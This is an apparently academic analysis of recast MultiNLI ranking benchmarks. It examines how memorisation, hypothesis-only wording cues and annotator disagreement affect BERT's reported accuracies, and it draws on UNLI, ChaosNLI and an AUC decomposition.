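A model could do well on the recast MultiNLI pairs without comparing either hypothesis with the premise. It could memorize which sentences won or lost in training, or learn which kinds usually win, such as vague ones, and which usually lose, such as those containing "nobody". Unseen premises and flipped neutral sentences make memorizing less useful, but they don't stop a model from relying on wording shared by a whole class of hypotheses. This limits what anyone can conclude from the 93.6% on MNLI1 and the 87.9% on MNLI2 that Li and colleagues report for log loss.

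### A model that only remembers

Imagine a model with a perfect memory and no other ability. It gives a sentence +1 if the sentence won its pair in training, −1 if it lost, and 0 if the model has never met it. When two scores are equal, the model has to guess, so a tie should count as half a right answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) builds this into its definition of accuracy for models that rank chatbot answers:

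accuracy = (1/|S|) Σ ( 1[ r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻) ] + ½ · 1[ r(x, y⁺) = r(x, y⁻) ] )

Here S is the set of pairs, r is the score, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ is the worse one. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

None of MNLI1's test premises appear in its training data, because Williams and colleagues split MultiNLI so that no premise occurs in more than one part. The memory model therefore has no record of either hypothesis in a test pair and scores both 0. Every pair is a tie, so the model's accuracy is 50%.

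On MNLI2 the same model does much worse. The sentences about stopping show why. Depending on which pair went into training, there are two cases:

| Training pair | Test pair | Test scores, right choice first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I stopped in my tracks" beats "I stopped running right where I was" | "I stopped running right where I was" should beat "I continued on my way" | −1 and 0 | wrong |
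| "I stopped running right where I was" beats "I continued on my way" | "I stopped in my tracks" should beat "I stopped running right where I was" | 0 and +1 | wrong |

The memory model gets 0% accuracy on flipped neutrals because a neutral sentence that won in training should now lose, and one that lost should now win. This result depends on the model scoring new sentences midway between winners (+1) and losers (−1). If it scored them above +1, it would always prefer the new sentence, which is right when that sentence is the entailment and wrong when it is the contradiction. If it scored them below −1, it would always prefer the neutral sentence, which is right only when the new sentence is the contradiction. No fixed score gets both cases right, so with equal numbers of each, the memory model cannot exceed 50% on flipped neutrals.

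A real model combines memory with other abilities. If memory alone decides a share m of the test pairs and the model answers the rest with accuracy a, its accuracy on flipped neutrals is (1 − m) · a. An accuracy of 87.9% means that m cannot be above 12.1%, even if the model makes no mistakes on the other pairs. But what BERT memorized about a neutral sentence only raises or lowers a score, which changes the answer only when the two scores are otherwise close. BERT may therefore have memorized something about many more than 12.1% of the sentences, with little effect on its choices.

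### Whether BERT had memorised anything

Li and colleagues trained for at most three passes through the data, and it is not obvious how much a language model memorises in that time. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with wrong labels, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) trained BERT on such data and found that it first learned the general patterns, then changed little for a while, and only later began to memorise the wrong labels. An image network that was also pretrained started memorising at once.

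How soon models memorise errors depends on the kind of error. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared simulated and real errors in data for recognising names, training models for 100 passes. The models memorised the simulated errors late, as in the earlier experiments, but began memorising the real ones immediately. MultiNLI's errors are real, so three passes may be enough to memorise some of them.

In most MNLI2 training pairs, though, the sentence labelled more plausible really is the more plausible of the two. A model that has learned to compare hypotheses with premises already ranks such a pair correctly, so it gains little from memorising it. Memorising would matter most for pairs that the model's general rule gets wrong. If BERT finds a neutral sentence more plausible than the entailment paired with it, training keeps lowering the neutral sentence's score, and at test time that sentence has to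 score higher than a contradiction.

A model can score highly on new premises and still have memorised some of its training examples. *Reason to Rote* (2025) taught language models arithmetic with some false sums mixed in, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By the end of training, the models answered new sums almost perfectly and also reproduced the false ones. A score of 93.6% on MNLI1 is likewise compatible with a good deal of memorisation, since memorised answers don't apply to unseen premises. Testing on the flipped neutral sentences would reveal that memorisation.

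Log loss keeps lowering the score of a neutral sentence that lost in training, while margin loss stops once the gap between the two scores reaches 0.2. If memorising how single sentences fared in training had done much harm at test time, accuracy should have been lower with log loss, but it was 87.9% with both. This is only weak evidence that the harm was small, because each loss had one training run. The evidence is weaker still because Li and colleagues used early stopping to select the best model and list only one evaluation set for MNLI2. If they selected on those pairs, they favoured models that had not yet memorised much.

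### Habits that carry over to new premises

In 2015, Bowman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI, using features such as the words and two-word phrases of the hypothesis and pairs of words across the two sentences. It got 99.7% of the training items right and 78.2% of the test items. Each photo caption occurs in only one part of SNLI, so the test premises were new to the classifier. Testing on new premises therefore removed the 21.5 points of accuracy that depended on the particular training items and left the 78.2% that carried over to new captions.

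Only some of what a model carries over to unseen premises is a real relation between the sentences. Using SNLI's hypotheses alone, Gururangan and colleagues' classifier scored 67% on test items whose captions were also new. Its training data didn't include those items, but it did include thousands of other contradictions with "sleeping" in them.

Bowman and colleagues caught a few workers using the same sentence under several premises and prohibited this in their instructions. A model could memorise such a sentence and apply what it remembered to a new premise, so these cases fall between memory and habit.

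### Splitting the score into three parts

To see exactly what a pair removes, picture a large table with a row for every premise, a column for every hypothesis, and the model's score F(p, h) in each cell. Any such table can be split into three parts:

F(p, h) = u(p) + v(h) + w(p, h)

u(p) is the average of the premise's row. v(h) is the average of the hypothesis's column minus the average of the whole table, so it is high for sentences the model scores as plausible under almost any premise. The remainder, w(p, h), depends on how this hypothesis fits this premise. Inference from a premise has to happen in w, which a hypothesis-only model lacks because it has only v.

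When two hypotheses share a premise, the gap between their scores is

F(p, h) − F(p, h′) = [ v(h) − v(h′) ] + [ w(p, h) − w(p, h′) ]

The term u(p) cancels because it adds the same amount to both choices' scores, so a premise's length, tone or topic alone can't help a model choose between them. But the difference v(h) − v(h′) remains. If "outdoors" raises v and "nobody" lowers it, a model can rank a sentence containing "outdoors" above one containing "nobody" without seeing the premise.

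Flipping the neutral sentences does not reduce this advantage. In both the training and test pairs of MNLI2, entailments are always the right choice, contradictions are always the wrong one, and neutral sentences can be either. Flipping changes whether a given neutral sentence is right, but neutral sentences as a class still rank between the other two. A hypothesis-only model that has learned to rank entailment-like wording highest, contradiction-like wording lowest and everything else in between will therefore do about as well on flipped neutrals as on other neutral pairs, provided it has not also memorised the sentences. To cancel v, the same two sentences must appear again with a context that makes the other one right, as they do in mirrored pairs.

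Some of v reflects real plausibility rather than annotation artifacts. The claim that the ocean is carbonated, from JOCI, is implausible under nearly every premise, so a reasonable judge of plausibility should give it a low v. The same mixture occurs in models that score chatbot answers. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave such models four extra pieces of information: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. Only the similarity requires the prompt, so the other three belong to v. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct item scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. With text alone, all ten of their models stayed below 0.74, and with the extra features the best reached 0.84. A toxic answer is usually bad whatever the question, but a preference for long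 answers may just be a habit of the people who chose between them, and the two can't be distinguished by the size of v.

### How far could wording alone go?

Nobody has measured v on the recast pairs, so this example uses made-up numbers. Suppose that v follows a normal distribution in each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.6 for entailments, 0 for neutral sentences and −0.6 for contradictions. The three distributions overlap heavily, and many contradictions have a higher v than many entailments.

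Take an entailment and a neutral sentence at random. The difference between their values of v has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The hypothesis-only model is right when this difference is positive. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, the results are:

- Entailment against neutral, and neutral against contradiction: Φ(0.6 / 1.41) ≈ 66%
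- Entailment against contradiction: Φ(1.2 / 1.41) ≈ 80%

A model that never reads the premise would score about 66% on MNLI2, which has only neutral pairs. If the three kinds of pair are equally common in MNLI1, it would score (66 + 66 + 80) / 3, or about 71%, on that test. These scores are about 16 and 21 points above chance.

The means of 0.6 and −0.6 are invented, but they are not extravagant. If the same model had to name the label instead, its best rule would be to pick the class with the nearest mean, and it would be right 49% of the time. Real hypothesis-only classifiers do better than that on MultiNLI. Gururangan and colleagues got 53.9% and Saxon and colleagues about 60%. Moving the means further apart until the label accuracy matches gives these figures, still as an illustration:

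| Distance between neighbouring means | Accuracy in naming the label | Neutral pairs (MNLI2) | Entailment against contradiction | All pairs (MNLI1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 49% | 66% | 80% | 71% |
| 0.79 | 54% | 71% | 87% | 76% |
| 1.05 | 60% | 77% | 93% | 82% |
| 1.87 | 77% | 91% | 99.6% | 94% |

The last row is calculated backwards from the MNLI1 score. A hypothesis-only classifier would have to label about 77% of MultiNLI correctly for wording alone to produce 93.6%, and these classifiers scored far lower. So BERT was very probably using the premise for a good part of its score. The size of that part is unknown, because 71%, 76% and 82% are all possible starting points and none of them was measured.

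The table may overstate the accuracy on pairs, since it leaves out words like "because" that a real classifier can use to recognise neutral sentences, and these help more with naming labels than with ranking. It may also understate that accuracy, since it treats the two hypotheses as unrelated, although one worker normally wrote both about the same premise. If that worker likes long sentences, both will be long, and the shared habit cancels like u, which can make the remaining differences in style easier to exploit. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two values of v, the 66% in the first row becomes 73%.

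### Pairwise accuracy and AUC

Researchers often report the strength of such cues as an AUC instead of a pairwise accuracy. For example, *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.641 on MultiNLI and 0.591 on SNLI from six surface features of the hypothesis, such as its length and its negations. Both measures give the probability that a right choice outscores a wrong one, but pairwise accuracy compares only choices that share a premise.

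Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, make the relation exact. If the items fall into groups, then

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · AUCᵢⱼ

where AUCᵢⱼ is the probability that a correct item from group i outscores an incorrect item from group j, and wᵢⱼ is the share of all comparisons that involve those two groups. When every premise is a group, the terms with i = j are the comparisons that pairwise accuracy counts.

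The toy example has six items in two groups. In one group, the correct items score 0.9 and 0.8 and the incorrect one 0.4. In the other, the correct item scores 0.6 and the incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.3. The correct item scores higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons between a correct and an incorrect item, so the AUC is 0.889. Only four of the nine comparisons are within a group, and the correct item scores higher in three of those, which would be a pairwise accuracy of 75%.

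With many premises, very few of the comparisons in the AUC are within a premise. If 1,000 premises each supply one right and one wrong sentence, only 1,000 of the million comparisons are. The AUC and pairwise accuracy can still agree closely, and for a hypothesis-only model they do, because its score, v(h), doesn't depend on the premise. In the example with means of 0.6, 0 and −0.6, the AUC is 0.707 on MNLI1, where the pairwise accuracy was 71.0%, and 0.658 on MNLI2, where it was 66.4%. The AUC is slightly lower because it sometimes compares two neutral sentences, and the model ranks those correctly only half the time. Correlation between hypotheses by the same writer would widen the difference.

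For a model that reads the premise, the measures can differ more, because u(p) no longer cancels when the sentences belong to different premises. Both losses that Li and colleagues used depend only on gaps within a premise, so training does not push the model to keep u comparable across premises. *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank (2020)*, which is about ordering products in a shop's search results, describes the usual remedy for scores that are not comparable across lists, which is to calculate the AUC within each list and average the results. With one right and one wrong sentence per list, that average is the pairwise accuracy.

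### From 93.6% to 87.9%

BERT scored 5.7 points lower on MNLI2 than on MNLI1. Memorization may not account for the whole drop, because MNLI2 differs from MNLI1 in several other ways, most of which would lower the score even for a model that had memorized nothing.

The biggest difference is that MNLI2 lacks the pairs of an entailment and a contradiction, which are presumably the easiest and make up about a third of MNLI1. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy by kind of pair, but a rough estimate is possible. If BERT got 99% of these easier pairs right, its accuracy x on the neutral pairs follows from

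93.6 = (99 + 2x) / 3

which gives x ≈ 90.9%. On this estimate, 2.7 of the 5.7 points come from dropping easy pairs, and about 3 points remain for all other causes together. The result depends only moderately on the 99%:

| Assumed accuracy on entailment against contradiction | Implied accuracy on MNLI1's neutral pairs | Points left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 93.6% (no easier than the rest) | 93.6% | 5.7 |
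| 97% | 91.9% | 4.0 |
| 99% | 90.9% | 3.0 |
| 100% | 90.4% | 2.5 |

With 8,200 test pairs in MNLI1, the 90.9% also has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way from sampling alone.

MNLI2 also has only about a third as much training data as MNLI1, and each neutral sentence in its training pairs is either always the better choice or always the worse one. In MNLI1, the same neutral sentence is usually the better choice in some pairs and the worse choice in others, so the model is trained more directly to rank neutral sentences in the middle.

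MNLI1 and MNLI2 also differ, less visibly, in label quality, because only MNLI1's test pairs come from data with checked labels. Williams and colleagues checked labels only in the development and test data, where the official label is the one the majority chose. In the training data, which MNLI2 uses, the label is the one the sentence's writer intended. In the checked data, the majority chose a different label from the writer for 5.6% of the sentences, and another 1.8% had no majority label.

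This could account for much of the remainder. A neutral pair has two sentences, so at 5.6% per sentence, about 11% of MNLI2's test pairs should contain one that a majority would relabel. Suppose the new label matches the rival's in half of these cases. Then 5.6% of the test pairs have no right answer, and a model that gets 50% of them instead of 90.9% loses 2.3 points. The half is a guess, and the loss may well be smaller. A worker who meant to write a neutral sentence probably used wording typical of one, and BERT can pick up on that even when other readers think the sentence is an entailment. Still, 3 points is not much to divide among three or four causes.

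Finally, MNLI2's test reuses premises from training. For the neutral sentences, this reuse creates the penalty on memory. It may also help if BERT interprets a premise better after training on it, which would hide part of the penalty. Both tests draw on the five genres in MultiNLI's training data, so they do not differ in genre.

If memory accounted for all of the remaining 3 points, it would have decided about 3% of the test pairs, by the formula (1 − m) · a with a at 90.9%. Smaller training data and noisier labels probably account for some of those points, so the true share is probably lower, unless familiar premises helped BERT noticeably. The fall from 93.6% to 87.9% is therefore poor evidence that BERT relied on memory, and somewhat better evidence that it did not.

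### The missing controls

Two more scores would settle most of this. A hypothesis-only model's score on the recast pairs would show how much v contributes, and a score on reused premises without the flip would show how much the flip lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues report neither, and did not need them to compare losses.

No later work appears to report either number. Poliak and colleagues had tested MultiNLI without its premises a year earlier, but they predicted the three labels rather than ranking pairs. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference (2019)* used probabilities that people assign to SNLI sentences, so a hypothesis-only model yields a rank correlation there instead of a pairwise accuracy. Wang and colleagues returned to the margin loss in 2025, but they tested their rankings on COPA, HellaSwag and δ-NLI.

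The experiment itself would be cheap. The obvious unflipped control is to let a neutral sentence that lost to an entailment in training lose to another entailment in the test, but MultiNLI's workers wrote only one hypothesis of each kind per premise. There is a way around this that needs no new sentences. Divide the roughly 136,000 premises behind MNLI2 at random into three groups, train one model on all the training pairs together, and test it only on neutral pairs:

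| Group of premises | Pairs in training | Pairs in the test | Memory alone | Wording alone (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record kept | entailment against contradiction | both neutral pairs | 100% | 66% |
| Record reversed | one neutral pair | the other neutral pair | 0% | 66% |
| New | none | both neutral pairs | 50% | 66% |

In the first group, the entailment won and the contradiction lost in training, and both keep those roles when paired with the neutral sentence in the test. The second group, where the records are reversed, is MNLI2's design. Because a single model is tested on all three groups, the kinds of test pair, the quality of the labels and the amount of training data are the same for each. A model that doesn't use its memory of the training sentences should score about the same on all three. The gap between the first two groups measures the effect of that memory. If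 the model scores higher on both than on the third group, which has new premises, then having seen a premise before helps in itself.

The same model should then be trained the same way with every premise hidden. A hypothesis-only classifier such as the one in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference (2026)* ends in a layer that outputs probabilities for the three labels. For ranking, that layer would instead output one number, v(h), with the same training loss as the full model.

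The hypothesis-only score on new premises is the one to use, because a model can remember a hypothesis even when the premise is hidden. On flipped neutrals, that memory would lower the score and hide the cues in the wording. If memory led to the wrong answer on a fifth of the pairs and wording gave 66% on the rest, the hypothesis-only score on MNLI2 would be about 53%. Someone who ran only that test could easily conclude that the pairs were free of artifacts.

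Anyone who still has the 2019 model could report its accuracy on MNLI1 separately for each kind of pair, without any new training. That would replace the assumed 99% with a measured figure and show how much of the 5.7 points needs explaining.

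## Does a neutral sentence belong between an entailment and a contradiction?

A recast pair has a right answer only if entailments are more plausible than neutral sentences, and neutral sentences are more plausible than contradictions. Under strict definitions, this ranking always holds. If the premise is true, a hypothesis that follows from it has a probability of 1, a hypothesis that conflicts with it has a probability of 0, and a neutral hypothesis has a probability somewhere in between, not necessarily near 0.5.

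Crowd workers did not apply strict definitions. They labeled some sentences "entailment" that are only likely, and others "neutral" that are almost certain. Whether the ranking holds for their labels is therefore an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from asking people how likely the same sentences are.

### Rating sentences on a slider

In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues had crowd workers rate 61,597 pairs from SNLI. The resulting dataset is usually called UNLI. Workers saw five pairs at a time and moved a slider for each one to show how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. The slider had 10,000 steps, and this formula turned its position x into a probability:

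f(x) = σ(β(x − 5000))

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how steep the curve is. The middle of the slider means 50%. Near the ends, each step changes the probability only slightly, so a worker could distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Two or three workers rated each pair, and Chen and colleagues averaged their ratings.

In the training data, entailments averaged 0.927, neutral sentences 0.425 and contradictions 0.021. On average, then, the ranking holds, and neutral sentences even come close to the midpoint. But the average says little about any single neutral sentence. These five hypotheses all have the premise "A man is singing into a microphone", and all have the label "neutral" in SNLI:

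| Hypothesis | Rating |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

The five ratings average 42%, almost the same as for neutral sentences in general, but none is within 25 points of that average. The highest is above the average rating for entailments, and the lowest is below the average for contradictions. If each of the five sentences were paired with an entailment and a contradiction of average rating for the same premise, two of the ten recast pairs would be in the wrong order.

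Ratings also vary within the other two labels. Workers gave a rating of 78% to one SNLI entailment, that a boy who hits a ball with a bat is playing in a baseball game. They gave 50% to one contradiction, that a celebrating wrestler is undefeated. Such contradictions must be rare, because the average rating for contradictions is 2.1% and no rating is below 0, so at most 4.2% of them can be rated 50% or more. By the same reasoning, at most 14.6% of entailments can be rated 50% or less. Most pairs in the wrong order therefore probably contain a neutral sentence rated near one end of the scale.

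UNLI should make it possible to count such pairs directly. Its training data has 7,931 premises with five neutral hypotheses each, plus 15,862 entailments and contradictions, exactly two per premise, which suggests one of each. If so, the data contains 79,310 pairs like those in MNLI2, with a human rating for each sentence. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the ratings put the two sentences in the same order as the labels.

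### How closely models matched the ratings

Chen and colleagues trained BERT to predict the ratings and measured its success by rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Ratings predicted by | Development data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, hypothesis only | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| BERT, trained on SNLI labels | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| BERT, trained on UNLI | 0.64 | 0.63 |
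| BERT, trained on SNLI labels and then UNLI | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| People | 0.73 | not measured |

For the second row, BERT was trained with each label replaced by its average rating, so it learned only three levels. It did worse than the UNLI model despite having about nine times as much training data. So the three labels carry information about likelihood but omit many of the distinctions people make.

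If we assume a joint normal distribution, we can roughly convert a rank correlation into pairwise accuracy. A correlation of 0.42 means ordering about 64% of randomly drawn pairs correctly, 0.63 means 73%, and 0.73 means 77%. Even with fresh human ratings, nearly a quarter of such pairs would be in the wrong order. Recast pairs should be easier to order, because the two hypotheses share a premise and their labels always differ.

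The hypothesis-only model's 0.42 partly reflects real plausibility rather than annotation artifacts, since some hypotheses, such as a man singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium, are unlikely under almost any premise. The human figure compares the average of three new ratings with the original average, and both contain noise, so a model could score higher. Wang and colleagues later trained larger models that reached 0.80 to 0.81 on UNLI.

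### Two kinds of neutral

The strongest criticism of UNLI is in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, where Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) argue that the label "neutral" covers two different situations. In a *true neutral*, the reader finds no strong reason to call the hypothesis entailed or contradicted, while in a *conflicting neutral* there are strong reasons for both. One of their examples depends on whether two embracing people face opposite ways, as in an ordinary embrace, or the same way, as when one hugs the other from behind.

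On this view, neutrality is not a point halfway along a scale, and averaging hides the difference. A UNLI score of 0.5 could mean that two workers both chose the middle, or that one chose 0 and the other chose 1. A third worker gave a rating when the first two differed by 20 points or more, but if the first two ratings were 0 and 1, the final average falls between 0.33 and 0.67 whatever the third rating is. The published data contains only the averages, so nobody can tell agreement on the middle from disagreement.

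Nighojkar and colleagues also object that UNLI's makers did not report β, or whether they averaged before or after applying the formula. The order can matter a great deal. If one worker's slider position means 50% and another's means 99.9%, averaging the probabilities gives 75%, while averaging the positions and then converting gives 97%.

Their last complaint is about the spread of the ratings. The original plot stretched the ends of the scale, so the three labels appeared to take up similar amounts of space. When Nighojkar and colleagues redrew it on an ordinary scale, the ratings for entailments and contradictions clustered near the ends, while those for neutral sentences covered the whole range and had two peaks, one of them near 0. They suggest that workers were unsure whether a neutral sentence belonged in the middle or at 0.

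That explanation is doubtful. Workers were instructed to judge how likely the hypothesis was, were given examples with suggested probabilities, and could see the probability they were assigning as they moved the slider. A worker who gave the national anthem hypothesis 0.6% was probably not confused, because most men who sing into microphones are singing something else. Many neutral hypotheses add a detail that is not in the premise, and specific details are often improbable, so a probability scale should produce a cluster near zero.

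The same reply applies to some of the items that Nighojkar and colleagues list as mismatches between UNLI and SNLI. Four of five SNLI annotators chose "neutral" for the claim that a singer on a dramatically lit stage is on *American Idol*, and UNLI's rating is 0.01. Four of five also chose "neutral" for the claim that a boy in a paddling pool is cooling off in summer, and the rating is 0.89. Both ratings are sensible and compatible with "neutral". Another item does look like a mistake, because the premise describes a woman on a ledge and the hypothesis says that a man sits there, yet the rating is 0.88.

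The evidence for two kinds of neutral is also weaker than the argument for them. Nighojkar and colleagues could not see why annotators had chosen a label, so they used the level of agreement as a stand-in. They trained five models to sort items into four classes. The models did worst when the fourth class contained every item with low agreement. They did better when only one label was divided by agreement, whether that label was neutral, entailment or contradiction. This is evidence against a single class for all disagreement, but it does not specifically support dividing neutral. Low agreement is also a crude stand-in, since three votes for neutral and two for entailment give no sign that anyone saw a contradiction.

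Asking annotators for their reasons is more direct. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected 1,415 explanations for 122 MultiNLI items and found that people sometimes choose the same label for different reasons. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Agree, Disagree, Explain* that some annotators chose different labels but gave similar explanations. A label is therefore an imperfect record of how someone understood a sentence. This supports the general complaint behind the distinction, if not the exact division into two.

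### Where the midpoint does harm

Nighojkar and colleagues point to findings that models trained on UNLI become worse at other tasks, which they take as a sign of a serious flaw in the data. One such finding comes from Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues (2021), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, who wanted to predict how a group of people would divide among the three labels. To train on UNLI, they had to turn each rating p into three shares:

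| Rating | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.5 | 0 | 2p | 1 − 2p |
| p of 0.5 or more | 2p − 1 | 2 − 2p | 0 |

Only a rating of exactly 50% becomes fully neutral. The national anthem sentence, rated 0.6%, becomes 98.8% contradiction, although SNLI's annotators labeled it neutral.

Meissner and colleagues used these shares to continue training a BERT model that had already learned NLI. On SNLI items with labels from 100 people each, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 59.6%, but only to 67.9% when they left out ratings below 0.05 or above 0.97. On similar MultiNLI items, it fell from 55.7% to 51.8%, but rose to 57.8% with the same filter. Much of the drop therefore came from extreme ratings, which this conversion turns into near-certain labels. They conclude that UNLI is "somewhat problematic" under this conversion.

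Li and colleagues' recasting uses the ranks 2, 1 and 0 only to decide which sentence should score higher. Both of their losses would therefore work the same way if neutral sentences had a rank of 1.9 instead of the midpoint, 1.

A scale can also represent conflicting readings if a model predicts a spread of ratings instead of one average. Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities their model gave to each bin of the scale with individual human ratings from an earlier study. Where people's ratings formed separate clusters, the model's probabilities often had separate peaks, even though they had not trained it on how people's ratings divide. In one item, the premise is about Babe Ruth's record of 60 home runs in one season, and the hypothesis is that he hit 60 home runs in his lifetime. The hypothesis is true if "60" means at least 60, and false if it means exactly 60.

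### What disagreement does to a pair

ChaosNLI is the largest source on how people divide over NLI labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe the dataset in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from the SNLI and MultiNLI development data, choosing items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Workers had to pass a test first, and easy control items were used to catch those who stopped paying attention. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021) later checked 100 of the MultiNLI items by hand in *Distributed NLI*. Only four had more than ten clearly wrong labels out of 100, so carelessness explains little of the disagreement.

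These votes give a simple estimate of the share of readers who would accept a recast pair. For a sentence labeled "neutral", let e and c be the shares of readers who would call it an entailment or a contradiction. The estimate assumes that all readers agree on the label of the other sentence. If that label is "entailment", readers who chose "neutral" or "contradiction" for the first sentence will prefer the entailment, as the recast pair requires. Readers who chose "entailment" for both sentences have no preference, so half of them count as agreeing. The estimated share is therefore 1 − e/2. If the other sentence is a contradiction, the share is 1 − c/2.

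| Hypothesis | Entailment / neutral / contradiction votes | Loses to an entailment | Beats a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The musicians near the stage are the most important part of the show | 3 / 76 / 21 | 98.5% | 89.5% |
| Some tourist information offices are very unhelpful | 25 / 49 / 26 | 87.5% | 87% |
| The narrator spotted Adrin preparing to fire pistols | 94 / 5 / 1 | 53% | 99.5% |

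The musicians' and Adrin's votes are from MultiNLI items about a theatre performance and a man cocking two pistols. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) includes the musicians' votes and those on another item, whose premise is that tourist offices can be very helpful. Only about half of the votes on that item are "neutral", and the rest are split almost evenly between the other two labels. Even so, nearly nine in ten readers would accept either pair. A sentence that half of readers called entailed and half called contradicted would still get 75% in each pair. Conflicting neutrals, the main concern of Nighojkar and colleagues, therefore do less damage to a ranking than to an average.

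The sentence about Adrin is more of a problem. Its original label was "neutral", by three votes to two, but 94 of 100 new readers called it an entailment. The correct ranking is clear when the sentence is paired with a contradiction, but close to a coin toss when it is paired with another entailment. In MNLI2, a neutral sentence of this kind could therefore be a fair test item or a meaningless one, depending on which of its two pairs was used.

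If only the neutral sentence is mislabelled, the worst result by this count is a tie. The order reverses only if both labels are wrong, or if the other sentence has the opposite of its correct label, such as "entailment" for a contradiction. Both cases are probably rare, but not every reversal can be detected from the three labels. Readers who call two sentences entailed may still find one more likely, as UNLI's workers did when they gave one entailment 100% and another 78%.

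### The highest score a fair judge could get

In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) counts how often MultiNLI's original annotators agreed, using all 10,000 items in the matched development data, which is also the source of MNLI1's test pairs:

| Votes for the commonest label | Items |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5,759 |
| 4 of 5 | 2,457 |
| 3 of 5 | 1,599 |
| No majority | 185 |

ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items are the 1,599 in the third row, so they overstate how often people disagree. The new majority label differed from the old one for 508 of them (31.8%), which is 5.2% of the 9,815 items with a majority label.

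By the same reasoning as for MNLI2's unchecked labels, about 10% of MNLI1's test pairs should contain at least one label that 100 readers would overturn. If the new label matches the other sentence's label in half of these pairs, about 5% of all pairs are ties, and a model that shares the readers' judgment loses about 2.5 points. If it matches in all of them, the model loses about 5 points. The ceiling for a fair judge of plausibility would then be about 95% to 97.5%. It should be closer to 95% for pairs with a neutral sentence, since neutral is the most common label among the 1,599 disputed items and an entailment paired with a contradiction rarely becomes a tie.

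By the earlier estimate, BERT got 90.9% of MNLI1's neutral pairs right and 9.1% wrong. Between a quarter and just over half of those errors could be guesses on pairs with no right answer. The highest achievable accuracy is probably even lower on MNLI2, because no majority vote corrected its labels.

The errors are unlikely to fall evenly on both kinds of neutral pair. In the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI, items with a neutral majority fell from 721 to 583, while those with an entailment majority rose from 513 to 741. Ties should therefore be more common when a neutral sentence is paired with an entailment than with a contradiction. In the SNLI part, neutral majorities rose from 677 to 813, so the same prediction would not hold for pairs built from SNLI.

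A model can score above this ceiling if it has learned what the original annotators would say rather than what most readers think. Nie and colleagues found signs of this on the disputed MultiNLI items, where all nine models they tested matched the old labels better than the new ones. RoBERTa-large, for example, got 67.4% with the old labels and 63.5% with the new. By contrast, a separate panel of 100 people matched 86% of the new majorities and 66% of the old on a sample of 200 items. On the SNLI items, however, the models matched the new labels better. The models may have recognised wording that writers used for each label. They may also have learned a slightly different meaning of "neutral" from MultiNLI's training data. Either way, a near-perfect score on the recast pairs would be suspicious, since careful readers would not agree with every answer.

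One remedy is to keep only pairs in which all five annotators agreed on both sentences. This leaves about a third of MNLI1's test pairs if agreement on one sentence is unrelated to agreement on the other. MNLI2 cannot be filtered this way without new labels. A sentence's wording cannot substitute for annotators' votes either. Choi's study of formal semantic structure found that features such as negation and quantifiers explain only a few percent of the variation in disagreement on ChaosNLI's items. In the full development data, the type of quantifier or negation in a hypothesis could not separate high-agreement items from low-agreement ones, with an AUC of 0.484 on MultiNLI.

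### Asking language models for the missing labels

Language models could label all of MNLI2 cheaply, but their labels would not be equivalent to human ones. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the same NLI instructions that people had received and treated each response as if it came from a separate participant. They varied the responses by changing the generation settings, using different sizes of the same model, and pooling different models. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but they also made idiosyncratic judgments, and their patterns of disagreement differed from people's. Their explanations were longer and less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models should not simply replace human annotators.

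*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares models with human coders across 14 studies of other kinds of text annotation, is more encouraging. Models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about, and they disagreed with each other more on those texts too. If the same is true of NLI, disagreement among models could help find recast pairs that lack a clear answer. People would still have to decide the answers, since models may agree on a pair only because they have all learned to associate its wording with the same label.

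## What happens when the context is changed so that the other choice becomes right?

In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) neutralised cues in the choices of COPA questions by keeping both alternatives and writing a new premise that made the other one right. For example, "He got a hole in his sock" is the wrong explanation for a broken toe, but it would explain why a man hid his feet. The old and new questions form a mirrored pair, with the same two choices but different contexts, so each choice is right once.

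MNLI2's flipped neutrals keep the same premise and change the competing choice. To make the other choice right by changing the context, someone would have to write a new premise, such as "I walked on without a pause" in place of "I just stopped where I was".

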